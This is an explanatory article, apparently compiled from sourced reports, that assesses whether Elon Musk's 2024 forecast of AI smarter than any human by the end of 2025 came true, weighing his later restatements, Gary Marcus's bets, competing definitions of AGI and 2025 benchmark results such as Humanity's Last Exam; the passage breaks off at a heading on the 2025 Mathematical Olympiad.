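# Did Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by 2025 come true?

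## What Musk forecast for 2025 and how he later restated it

Elon Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, which now includes xAI, the company he founded in 2023 that makes the Grok chatbot. He forecast several times during 2024 that artificial intelligence would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. Checking the forecast takes some care because he worded it with different hedges and slightly different deadlines, and has since made similar forecasts with later dates.

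Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches humans at intellectual tasks in general, though Musk has also used it for AI smarter than the smartest human. Superintelligence means AI that exceeds humans, and Musk defined it in June 2025 as smarter than any human at anything. A frontier system is one of the most capable AI models at a given date, such as Grok 4, OpenAI's GPT-5 or Google's Gemini 3 in 2025. Researchers compare these systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks by itself.

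### The forecasts up to the end of 2024

In an early forecast in 2017, Musk said he expected AI to outperform humans at everything around 2030 to 2040. He was responding to a study that predicted this would happen by 2060, according to Mehta (2026) in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*.

In July 2020, Musk gave a much nearer date than he had three years earlier. He told the New York Times that his work with AI at Tesla made him confident of a future in which AI is "vastly smarter than humans", and he put the time frame at "less than five years from now", or before July 2025. The Irish Times' *Elon Musk* reprints the conversation, in which he added that five years did not mean that everything would go to hell, only that things would get "unstable or weird". Headlines left out this qualification. Cuthbertson (2020), in *Elon Musk claims AI will overtake humans 'in less than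 five years'*, treated the forecast as a significant revision of earlier estimates. "Weird" is too vague to check, but "vastly smarter than humans" can be checked, and it is a stronger claim than the one Musk made in 2024.

Musk's 2024 forecasts began in March with a post on X. The fullest version came on 8 April, when Nicolai Tangen, who heads Norway's sovereign wealth fund, interviewed him live on X; Norges Bank Investment Management's *Elon Musk* (2024) confirms the date. Musk gave two forecasts in that interview. Early on, while discussing the AI race, he guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", as *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) reported the following day. Later, Tangen asked when "proper" AGI would come. Musk answered that if AGI meant smarter than the smartest human, it was "probably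 next year, within two years", as quoted in HeraldLIVE's *AI will be smarter than smartest human next year, says Tesla’s Musk* (2024). He made further forecasts on X in May, in a reply to Logan Kilpatrick, who works on AI products at Google, and in a December post.

| Date | Where | What Musk forecast | Deadline | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | New York Times interview | AI "vastly smarter than humans" | July 2025 | "I think" |
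| March 2024 | Post on X | AI smarter than any single human "next year" | End of 2025 | "probably" |
| 8 April 2024 | Tangen interview, on the AI race | AI "smarter than any one human" | "around the end of next year" | "my guess", "probably" |
| 8 April 2024 | Tangen interview, on AGI | AI "smarter than the smartest human" | "next year, within two years" | "I think", "probably" |
| May 2024 | Reply on X to Kilpatrick | AGI "next year" | End of 2025 | None |
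| December 2024 | Post on X | AI beyond the intelligence of any single human | End of 2025 | "increasingly likely" |

If intelligence is a single scale, smarter than "any one human" and smarter than "the smartest human" mean the same thing, but the April interview gave them different deadlines. "Within two years" of 8 April 2024 runs to April 2026, and Sherwood News (2026) counted it that way, writing a month beforehand that the window was about to close. HeraldLIVE's looser paraphrase, "by 2026", could extend to the end of that year. The later deadline applies only to Musk's answer about AGI. If AI had first passed the smartest human in February 2026, it would have met the two-year deadline but missed the end-of-2025 one.

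### How much "probably" commits a forecaster to

"Probably" means more likely than not, so Musk was giving odds of better than even, but the word does not specify how much better. A forecaster who gives a 60% chance expects to be wrong four times in ten, so a single miss does not show that 60% was a bad number. Whether the event happened by the date is a yes-or-no question, separate from how sensible the odds were. One common way to score the odds is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the event did not happen, a forecast of 50% scores 0.25, one of 60% scores 0.36, and one of 90% scores 0.81. On a miss, any reading of "probably" therefore scores worse than a 50% forecast, though a reading close to 50% scores only slightly worse.

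"My guess", by contrast, describes how much evidence lies behind the number and doesn't change the number. "Increasingly likely", in the December post, means that the probability was rising but doesn't specify how high it was. Taken alone, the phrase could describe a rise from 10% to 20%. But three forecasts earlier that year had already put the event at "probably" or better, so it is hard to read as anything but a firmer version of the same claim. The May reply had no hedge, although a short answer on social media is unlikely to give careful odds.

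Musk's 2024 statements all concern one event, so they come true or fail together. They should count as a single forecast, made with growing confidence, when assessing his record as a forecaster, and the 2020 forecast should count separately.

Musk based his April forecast mainly on the growth of hardware. He told Tangen that the amount of computing equipment devoted to AI was growing at least tenfold a year, perhaps tenfold every six to nine months, and that software breakthroughs were adding to this. He then gave his guess about the end of 2025 without explaining how much intelligence a given increase in computing power would produce, although his forecast depended on that relationship.

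Musk did list things that might slow AI's progress. The transcript in Metacast's *Elon Musk TROLLS Interviewer!!!* (2024) is garbled in places but clear enough on these. He said that chips had been the bottleneck in 2023 and that voltage transformers, which step electricity down for a data centre, were becoming the bottleneck in 2024. Electricity would be next, in a year or two, "or certainly three". Training data was also running short, because all the books ever written contain too little text, so developers would need real-world video or synthetic (computer-generated) data. Musk said the second version of Grok was training on roughly 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and the third would need 100,000.

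The interview does not support treating these limits as conditions that would void the forecast if power or chips ran short. Musk described the bottlenecks and gave his date in the same conversation without stating any conditions, so the date already allowed for them. In January 2026 he did call electrical power the limiting factor for deploying AI, but he predicted that the industry would start making more chips than it could switch on "maybe even later this year", which is too late to explain a missed date in 2025.

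### The restatements of 2025

Musk began to push back the date before 2025 was over. In June 2025, at an event for young founders held by the start-up investor Y Combinator, he said that digital superintelligence might arrive that year and, if it did not, would arrive the next year "for sure". He defined superintelligence there as smarter than any human at anything. His forecast for 2025 had weakened from "probably" to "may", and the year he was nearly certain of was now 2026. The target had arguably become harder too, because an AI could be cleverer than any one person overall and still be worse than somebody at something.

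Three weeks later xAI launched Grok 4, which it introduced as the world's most powerful AI model, according to Fortune (2025). Musk said Grok 4 was smarter than almost all graduate students in all disciplines at once, and xAI had exam scores to support this. He added that it might at times lack common sense and had not yet invented new technology or discovered new physics, though he thought both were only a matter of time.

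This is the closest Musk came in 2025 to saying the forecast had been met, but it falls well short. No graduate student is good at every discipline, so "in all disciplines at once" does describe an ability beyond any one person. But "almost all graduate students" is a much lower bar than the best physicist or engineer alive. Musk also said that new technology and new physics were missing, and those are what people have in mind when they call someone the smartest in the world.

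By the autumn Musk was talking about xAI's next model, Grok 5. On 17 September he posted, "I now think @xAI has a chance of reaching AGI with @Grok 5", adding "Never thought that before". TechRadar's *Elon Musk thinks Grok 5 might actually reach AGI* (2025) noted that the model was due by the end of the year. In October he put the probability at 10% and rising. Futurism's *AGI in the Sky* recorded that shortly afterwards he wrote that Grok 5 would be "AGI or something indistinguishable from AGI", which is hard to reconcile with 10%. In November he again put the probability at 10%, and called Grok 5 the first model to have a non-zero chance of reaching AGI.

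Musk's 10% estimate applied only to Grok 5, whereas his "probably" of 2024 applied to AI from any developer. A rival's system could have met the 2025 forecast even if Grok 5 failed, so the lower estimate doesn't show that Musk had all but given up on the forecast by October. His autumn statements do imply that xAI itself released no AGI in 2025. If Grok 5 was the first of its models with any chance of being AGI, then Grok 4 was not AGI in his view, and xAI did not release Grok 5 that year.

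In December, Musk told xAI staff that the company could reach AGI as early as 2026. Gizmodo compared this with his earlier forecast and drily noted that the earlier one still had a few weeks to come true.

### Davos and after

On 22 January 2026, three weeks after the deadline, Larry Fink of the investment company BlackRock interviewed Musk at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. According to the transcript published by the Forum, Musk said that AI "smarter than any human" might arrive by the end of 2026, and that he would expect it "no later than next year". He added that by 2030 or 2031 AI would be smarter than all of humanity collectively. Some reports wrongly had him saying that his 2025 forecast had come true. NDTV's *Elon Musk Sees AI Outsmarting 'All Of Humanity' In Next Five Years* (2026), for example, quoted him as saying that AI was already "smarter than any individual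 human".

Musk's two-year deadline of April 2026 then passed in much the same way. In March, a month before the deadline, he said that Tesla would be one of the companies to make AGI, which still put AGI in the future. Sherwood News commented that neither Tesla's self-driving software nor its Optimus robot showed anything resembling general intelligence.

Two of Musk's mid-2026 statements concern a different milestone, AI exceeding the combined intelligence of all humans, though they are often confused with the 2025 forecast. In June, Musk said this would take four to five years, according to Dunya News' *AI technology will soon surpass human intelligence, predicts Musk* (2026). In July, he told The Economist in *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026) that it would take roughly five years, after which there would be nothing AI could not do better than humans "apart from being human,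 perhaps". Like his forecast for AI smarter than any single human, this one has moved later. In April 2024 he had also predicted five years, which pointed to 2029, so his July 2026 estimate pushed the date to about 2031.

On 31 August 2026, Musk made a forecast that no longer compared AI with a single person. Replying to Guillermo Rauch, who heads the software company Vercel, he wrote that by the end of 2027 AI would be superhuman at "anything digital", by which he meant any task that does not involve "shaping atoms". Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* (2026) took this to cover coding, research, writing, legal work and design, which is a fair reading, though the post does not list them. In September, the AI researcher François Chollet revisited his 2021 prediction that nearly every science would turn into a branch of computer science over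 ten to twenty years. Musk called that timeline conservative and wrote that AI would "beat all fields" by the end of 2027 or, at the latest, 2028.

Musk's expected date moved from the 2030s to 2025 between 2017 and 2024, and has since moved later. Mehta's description of a timeline that "keeps shrinking" fits only the first period. The forecast wait has stayed about the same for more than two years: about twenty months in April 2024, eleven to twenty-three months at Davos, and fifteen to twenty-seven months in the September 2026 version.

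### Whether the later dates concede the miss

In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus compares the April 2024 forecast with the August 2026 post and concludes that all Musk did was "quietly push back the date, from 2025 to 2027". Marcus had offered to bet a million dollars against each prediction and got no answer either time.

Musk's Davos forecast of 22 January 2026 is strong evidence that he did not think his April 2024 forecast had come true. In April 2024 he predicted AI "smarter than any one human" "around the end of next year". At Davos he predicted AI "smarter than any human" and said it might arrive by the end of 2026, or else in 2027. He would not have said this if he believed it had arrived in 2025. He also had good reason to claim that it had, since he owned an AI company with a product to sell and had a forecast on record.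 "Around the end of next year" arguably allows for a date as late as 22 January 2026, but not for the end of that year.

Marcus's own pairing is the weaker one, because being superhuman at anything digital requires more than being smarter than any single person. An AI would have to beat the best tax lawyer at tax law, the best film editor at editing, and the best person at every other job done at a computer. Someone could consistently believe that AI overtook every individual in general intelligence in 2025 but will need until 2027 to win at every task. The August post is therefore a concession only if the 2025 forecast meant superiority at everything. Musk's June 2025 definition of superintelligence supports that reading, but his 2024 wording doesn't require it. The September post has a further problem because, as Mehta points out, it is open to interpretation what it would mean for AI to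 "beat" a field.

Even the Davos remark shows only that in January 2026 Musk did not think his forecast had come true. He might have been mistaken about that, just as he might have been in 2024. He had never said what test an AI would have to pass to count as smarter than any human, so his opinion that none had passed is one informed person's impression of the systems that existed at the time.

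## Choosing a test for "smarter than any human"

Since Musk named no test, anyone judging his forecast has to choose one. The choice matters because AI in 2025 was far better than people at some kinds of intellectual work and plainly worse at others. Most readings of the forecast use one of three tests. Under the every-task test, AI passes only if no human does better at any intellectual task. Under the breadth test, it passes if no single person could match its results across many subjects taken together. Under the threshold test, it passes if it reaches benchmark scores that someone named in advance.

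An AI could pass the breadth test and still fail the every-task test. Suppose an AI scores 70 out of 100 in each of law, medicine and physics, while the top expert in each field scores 95 in that field and 20 in the other two. The AI averages 70 and each expert averages 45, so the AI beats all of them on breadth. But it fails the every-task test because an expert outscores it in every subject.

Let A(t) be the AI's score on task t and H(i, t) be person i's score on the same task. The every-task test requires A(t) ≥ H(i, t) for every person and every task. The breadth test requires only that the AI's average score across all tasks be higher than each person's average. The every-task test in effect compares AI with an imaginary person who is as good as the best human in every field.

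### The every-task test

Gary Marcus proposed a version of this test within days of the April 2024 interview. He took Musk to mean that by the end of 2025 AI would match people at every kind of intellectual work. To disprove that claim, a critic would need only one such task that the best humans can do and AI can't. Marcus thought there were hundreds of these tasks at the time, and perhaps millions.

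The day after the interview, Marcus offered to bet Musk $1 million that AI superior to the smartest individual humans would not arrive by the end of 2025. According to Marcus's open letter, *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, Damion Hankejh, an investor who runs the company ingk.com, offered moments later to raise the stake to $10 million. Musk did not reply, and his staff did not answer the Wall Street Journal when it asked about the bet. An even-money bet should appeal to anyone who thinks an event more likely than not, so the silence is mild evidence that Musk used "probably" loosely. But a billionaire has little to gain from winning a million dollars and might not want to give a critic the publicity. Because nobody took the bet, no judge had to decide whether AI had met its terms.

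Marcus also listed eleven things that ordinary people do and that he seriously doubted AI would be able to do by the deadline. Seven of them need a body or a vehicle:

- driving in an unfamiliar place, even with hand-lettered signs
- driving off-road without maps
- learning to ride a mountain bike on forest trails
- cleaning an unfamiliar house
- making coffee or breakfast in a stranger's kitchen
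- babysitting in an unfamiliar home
- looking after an elderly or infirm person

The other four are learning almost any new video game within hours, following a new film and knowing when to laugh, writing biographies and obituaries without making things up, and writing legal briefs without inventing cases. He added three tasks that only the most skilled people manage: writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries.

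The physical tasks are a poor test of "smarter". Marcus's own rule covers only intellectual work, so mountain biking shouldn't count. Driving is less clear, because interpreting a hand-lettered detour sign takes judgement. Removing all seven physical tasks doesn't help Musk much, because the forecast would still be wrong if AI failed any one of the remaining tasks.

A more serious problem with the every-task test is that one odd failure can decide the result. If we applied the same rule to people, hardly anyone would be smarter than anyone else. Einstein would not count as smarter than a Finnish schoolchild, who speaks better Finnish. An AI that outdid every living scientist but couldn't finish a children's video game would also fail the test, yet few people would say that Musk had been wrong. Marcus seems to have expected a much broader failure. He conceded that AI might manage a few of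 his tasks by the end of 2025, "but all of them?" The test is more persuasive when AI fails at many ordinary tasks than when it fails at only one.

The best support for this test is that Musk defined superintelligence in June 2025 as smarter than any human at anything. But he was defining a different term, fourteen months after the Tangen interview, so the definition is weak evidence of what he meant in 2024.

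### The bet with Miles Brundage

In December 2024 Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed to bet with Marcus. The terms, set out in Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, address both of the problems above by leaving out physical tasks and requiring AI to manage only eight tasks out of ten.

Ordinary adults can do four of the tasks: understanding a new film, understanding a new novel, writing short biographies and obituaries, and learning a new video game. Two need an expert, who would have to write legal briefs or more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The last four are at the limit of what people can do, and consist of the books, screenplays and discoveries from Marcus's earlier list, plus translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Ten completely separate systems would not count, and each task may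 take only about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. If a panel of judges finds that AI can do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. Both men agreed that eight out of ten would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

The bet is still open, but its tasks are a useful test for 2025. Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of them by the end of that year. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly review of AI forecasts, graded this correct and named only reading comprehension as a task AI could "perhaps" pass. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* had also given Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

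Marcus's estimate on 2 September 2026 that the number of these tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero" is now out of date. Six days later OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics, as Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a version for the proof checker Lean, according to Scott Aaronson (2026) in *The Mathocalypse*.

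These results bear on two of the ten tasks. Solving a Millennium Prize problem is about as close to Nobel calibre as mathematics gets, though the judges would have to decide whether the solution was "paradigm-shifting" and how much people had helped. The proof-translation task has a more exact pass mark. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the challenge, Marcus and Brundage settled on 20 successes out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, using only proofs that build on existing formal libraries. AI can very probably do this too, because putting new research proofs into Lean takes much the same skill, but a pass would still require the 20-paper trial. One or two of the ten is therefore a fairer count than zero, even before reassessing the coding and reading tasks.

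None of those proofs existed at Musk's deadline. *The sky is supernatural* (Thompson, 2025) lists one translation of this kind among its AI discoveries for 2025, far short of twenty papers. In it, a system called Gauss formalised the strong Prime Number Theorem.

### The breadth test

Musk's 2024 wording gives the breadth test some support. He compared AI with "any one human" and "any single human", not with all the world's experts combined.

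His claim that Grok 4 beat almost all graduate students "in all disciplines simultaneously", which Fortune reported, was a comparison of this kind. The word "simultaneously" makes the claim much easier to meet, because each student is also judged on subjects they haven't studied. A physics student might still beat Grok 4 at physics. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions, covers more than a hundred subjects, so anyone taking it alone, even a professor, would have to guess at most of the questions. An AI could therefore outscore every individual on the whole exam and still lose to a specialist in each subject.

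The breadth test can be far too easy. A good library contains more facts than anyone can remember, but it isn't smart. If the subjects are mostly academic knowledge, GPT-4 had arguably passed the test in 2023, a year before the Tangen interview. Musk would then have been forecasting something that had already happened, which cannot be what he meant.

A harder version would add other kinds of intellectual work, such as learning a new job, finishing a long project or knowing when an answer is a guess. The result would depend on which tasks the average included and how much each one counted, and Musk specified neither. A sensible reading of the forecast probably lies between the two tests and requires AI to match the best people at most important kinds of intellectual work, without lacking any major ability that ordinary people have. The Brundage bet comes close to that, though its pass mark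 of eight is only a compromise between two people.

### The threshold test

Naming a score in advance makes it harder to argue about the result afterwards. In June 2025, Alan Thompson, an analyst who tracks AI models and is enthusiastic about their progress, wrote in *The sky is delivering* that any model scoring above 50% on HLE and above 90% on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, was likely to be a superintelligence. No model had reached both thresholds by then.

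Grok 4 Heavy came close within weeks. On 9 July, Thompson reported in *The Memo* (2025) that it had scored 44.4% on HLE and 88.9% on GPQA, which was 5.6 and 1.1 points short of the mark. He called it "proto-ASI", an early form of artificial superintelligence. Even if it had scored slightly higher, people might have disputed whether it qualified, because Grok 4 Heavy is several copies of Grok 4 working together with software tools, whereas Thompson's June ranking covered single models.

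By December, models had passed the GPQA mark. Gemini 3 Pro scored 93.8%, and OpenAI reported 92.4% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. None had passed the HLE mark, though. Thompson's criterion required more than 50%, and the best score he listed for the year was GPT-5.2's 50%. He ruled that no model had met both conditions in 2025 and wrote, "We have not yet seen a true ASI system". His judgment carries some weight because in the same report he put AI 96% of the way to AGI.

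Even so, a handful of extra right answers would have reversed the ruling, and he doesn't explain in either of his half-yearly reports why 50% and 90% should mark the start of superintelligence. He estimates each benchmark's ceiling, roughly the highest score that the quality of its questions should allow, at about 51.3% for HLE and about 80% for GPQA, which makes the thresholds look even stranger. If that GPQA estimate is right, a model could reach 90% only by matching some of the answer key's mistakes or by guessing luckily.

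Even a pass would not have confirmed Musk's forecast. Thompson's *Alan’s ASI indicators (first 50)* defines superintelligence as performance at the level of an expert human in practically any field. An AI could meet that definition and still be less capable than the best human in each field.

In mathematics, the Metaculus question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* resolved No. AI clearly missed the threshold, but the benchmark is hard and a world-class mathematician might not reach 85% either, so the result is little evidence of who is smarter.

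### A lower bar: the well-educated adult

Another useful test is whether AI in 2025 could match an ordinary educated person. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which Marcus co-wrote, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The definition is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a division of intelligence into broad abilities that psychologists developed from about a century of human test results. The researchers picked ten of these abilities, made each worth 10% of the total score, and adapted human tests to measure them in AI. A score of 100% counts as AGI.

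| Ability | GPT-4 (2023), out of 10 | GPT-5 (2025), out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total, out of 100 | 27 | 57 |

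GPT-5's worst result was a zero for storing new long-term memories. The tests for this include remembering the name of someone you met yesterday and summarising the end of a novel draft you read the day before. GPT-5 also scored zero out of four for avoiding hallucinations, false statements presented as fact. Its marks for memory retrieval all came from fluency, such as quickly listing many uses for a pencil.

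*A Definition of AGI* takes a simple average of the marks for its ten abilities, so a high mark in mathematics can make up for a low one in memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises this. A geometric mean, which multiplies the marks together before taking a root, would give GPT-5 a total of zero because its mark for memory is zero. The choice of average changes how close GPT-5 looks to AGI but not whether it passes, since a full score needs full marks for everything. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) likewise concludes that the systems in the 2025 study fail, because the definition requires parity across the full range of abilities. It also points out that the definition doesn't state whether performing well when prompted is enough.

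An AI that fails this lower bar almost certainly fails the every-task test. If an ordinary adult can remember yesterday's conversation and the AI can't, a human does better on at least one intellectual task. The failure counts for much less under the breadth test, because the scoring stops at the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 gets 10 for mathematics whether it is slightly or vastly better than that adult, so its greatest strengths cannot offset its weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues describe current AI as narrower than well-educated people overall but "far smarter on some specific tasks". Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 also came out after the study, so the 57% is not quite a year-end figure.

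### The argument that AI has already reached human level

Some researchers think standards like this one are too strict. The best-known statement of their case is a 2026 comment in Nature by Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* The four authors work in philosophy, computer science and linguistics at the University of California San Diego. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they argue that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are already generally intelligent, once we make fair comparisons and stop favouring the human way of doing things. An article from their university by Erika Johnson connects their argument to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to ask whether a machine could pass as human in a text conversation.

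They disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues largely about how many gaps a general intelligence can have. People have gaps too, and we don't usually deny that someone with severe amnesia is intelligent. On that view, GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage indicates a serious limitation but does not rule out general intelligence.

Musk's forecast requires much more than human-level AI, which falls somewhere within the range of human ability. AI smarter than any human has to be above the top of that range. A chess program that plays like a decent club member has reached human level, but a grandmaster will still beat it. Similarly, an AI can pass as human in conversation without matching the smartest person alive. So even if the Nature comment is entirely right, the 2025 forecast could still be wrong.

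### How observers ruled

A few weeks before the deadline, Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025) rejected Musk's May 2024 reply that AGI would come "next year", saying, "It wasn't true, of course." The article noted that AGI has no single agreed definition, but did not choose one before giving its verdict. In September 2026 Marcus wrote that the April 2024 forecast "Didn't come true", as his every-task rule implies. Taylor more cautiously called the forecast "Mostly false, though jagged capabilities make evaluation difficult". "Jagged" means very strong at some tasks and weak at others, so the verdict depends heavily on the test chosen.

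No formal ruling addressed Musk's exact words, but forecasting sites considered related questions. Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* resolved No. Claiming to have AGI is easier than building it, and AI companies have commercial reasons to make the claim, so the lack of a qualifying claim is evidence that none of them had built it.

On the prediction market Manifold, *Will we get AGI before 2027?* stood at 3% in 2026. The question also covers AGI that arrived by Musk's deadline, so traders thought the market's moderators were very unlikely to decide that it had. The 3% is partly a guess about how those moderators would decide, and one trader expected them to be conservative. Another trader complained that it was "a little ambiguous" whether AGI had to match the average human or the best one, whereas Musk's forecast requires AI to beat the best.

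## Checking the exam and contest results of 2025

The best evidence for Musk's forecast comes from the exams and contests of 2025, in which AI and people answered hard questions with checkable answers. Of these, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) covers the most subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, which supplies AI training data, released it in January 2025 and finalized it in April.

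### How HLE's makers chose the questions

Nearly 1,000 specialists from more than 500 institutions wrote the exam's questions, competing for $500,000 in prizes. One question asks for a translation of a Palmyrene inscription on a Roman tombstone, and another asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird supports. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, and about 14% of the questions include an image. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) explain how they filtered the submitted questions in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

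The exam's organisers first put each question to several leading models of 2024, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A question with a written answer went on to expert review only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could go on if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this test. Expert reviewers and the organisers then cut these down to the public exam and a private set, which they kept back to check whether developers had tuned their models to the public questions.

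The early scores were therefore low partly by design. OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0% on an exam from which the organisers had removed most of the questions it could answer, and it would surely have done better on an unfiltered exam by the same specialists. The filter also biases any comparison with people, because nobody removed the questions that people found easy. The filtering did not use later models, so it probably lowered their scores less.

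### The scores by the deadline

| System | Released in 2025 | Conditions | HLE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July | No tools | 25.4% |
| Grok 4 | July | With tools | 38.6% |
| Grok 4 Heavy | July | With tools | 44.4% |
| Grok 4 Heavy | July | With tools, text-only questions | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | August | No tools | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November | No tools | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | December | No tools | 41.0% |
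| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December | No tools | 34.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December | Web search and Python | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December | No tools | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December | Web search and Python | 50.0% |

The best scores by 31 December 2025 were thus 41.0% without tools, which Doshi (2025) reported in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, and 50.0% with tools, which OpenAI reported a week later. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) had thought models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of the year, so progress was close to what they expected. For comparison, a smaller version of xAI's February model scores 11.0%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 3 mini Reasoning*.

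Most of these numbers come from the companies selling the models. xAI's July results had not yet appeared on the exam's public leaderboard when Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* covered the launch. The leaderboard later listed Grok 4 at 24.5% and Gemini 3 Pro at 38.3% (University of Sydney, 2026), both within a point of the companies' own figures. For GPT-5.2, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 31.4%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*. That is three points below OpenAI's figure, possibly because OpenAI ran the model at its maximum reasoning effort. These checks suggest that the scores without tools are about right, but they don't confirm the higher scores with tools.

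xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) called Grok 4 Heavy the first model to score 50% on HLE, but the model's 50.7% score leaves out every question with an image. If xAI measured that score and the 44.4% on the whole exam in the same way, Grok 4 Heavy got only about 6% of the image questions right.

Web search also makes the scores less certain. The organisers removed questions that a search engine could easily answer, but anyone can download the public exam, so a model might find a question along with its answer. A developer might also train on the questions by accident. Scores on the private set would help to show whether either had happened, but Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard doesn't report any.

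GPT-5 had a calibration error of 50%. To measure this, the testers ask a model how confident it is in each answer and compare its confidence with how often it is right. A model that claimed to be 75% sure of every answer and got 25% right would have an error of 50%. Most of the models that the HLE team tested had errors above 70%, so GPT-5 was an improvement, but it still gave many wrong answers with confidence. A good chemist asked about Biblical Hebrew syllables, by contrast, usually knows that any answer would be a guess.

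### Mistakes in the answer key

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for scientific research, used human reviewers and AI to check HLE's chemistry and biology answers against published papers. It concluded that about 29% were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. HLE's own reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question, and the organisers did not require them to check the full solution.

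The filter probably made this problem worse. In an invented example, specialists submit 100 questions, and the answer key is wrong for four of them. The models correctly answer 80 of the other 96, so the organisers remove those 80. The four faulty questions stay in because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. They now make up four of the 20 remaining questions, which raises the error rate from 4% to 20%.

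The HLE team replied with its own review, in which several experts examined each question and the question's author could respond. In biology, chemistry and health, the experts disagreed with the answer key on about 18% of the questions. Counting every question that even one reviewer objected to would raise this to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. The team argued that a lone reviewer can miss an old paper that settles the answer, and that some questions draw on unpublished laboratory experience. That is a reasonable defence of some questions, but an answer that outsiders can't check is a weak basis for marking anyone wrong. The team estimated 15.4% disagreement for the whole public exam, based on a sample of 200 questions.

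Even under the larger estimate, the 2025 scores would not be near-perfect. If 15.4% of the exam's official answers are wrong and GPT-5.2 Pro lost the marks for all of those questions, it scored 50.0 out of a possible 84.6, or about 59% on the remaining questions.

### What a high score would mean

The HLE team wrote that high accuracy would show expert-level performance on questions with definite, checkable answers, but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities or artificial general intelligence". HLE does not test choosing what to investigate or noticing that a question is badly posed, which are large parts of research. The Independent nevertheless described it as a test "designed to identify artificial superintelligence" when it reported Gemini 3 Pro's record in November 2025.

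HLE also lacks a score for a person sitting the whole exam, so an invented mathematician will have to do. The mathematician answers half of the mathematics questions and 5% of the rest:

0.41 × 50% + 0.59 × 5% ≈ 23.5%

Grok 4 scored 25.4% without tools, which is higher than the mathematician's score on the whole exam. If it also got about 25% of the mathematics questions right, the mathematician answered twice as many of those correctly. In the mathematician's own specialty, say knot theory, the mathematician might score 90% and Grok 4 20%. Grok 4 is smarter than the mathematician under the breadth test, but it would fail the every-task test because a person is better at knot theory.

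If the mathematician answered every mathematics question correctly and 5% of the others, the total score on HLE would be 44%. It is hard to think of a real person who would score higher than that. By December, Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 41% without tools and GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 50% with them, so HLE is good evidence that AI passed the breadth test for academic questions with short answers.

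GPT-5.2 Pro fails the every-task test. It missed half of the HLE questions, and at least one person had done better on each sound question it missed, because the question's author had worked out the answer. This comparison doesn't require a human exam score.

Experts with PhDs average 65% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest 198 questions of GPQA, according to Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*. OpenAI reported 93.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro. This supports Musk's forecast more directly than HLE does, since it shows AI well ahead of typical specialists and not just ahead of people guessing outside their field. But 65% is an average, and the best physicist alive would presumably do much better on the physics questions.

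### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

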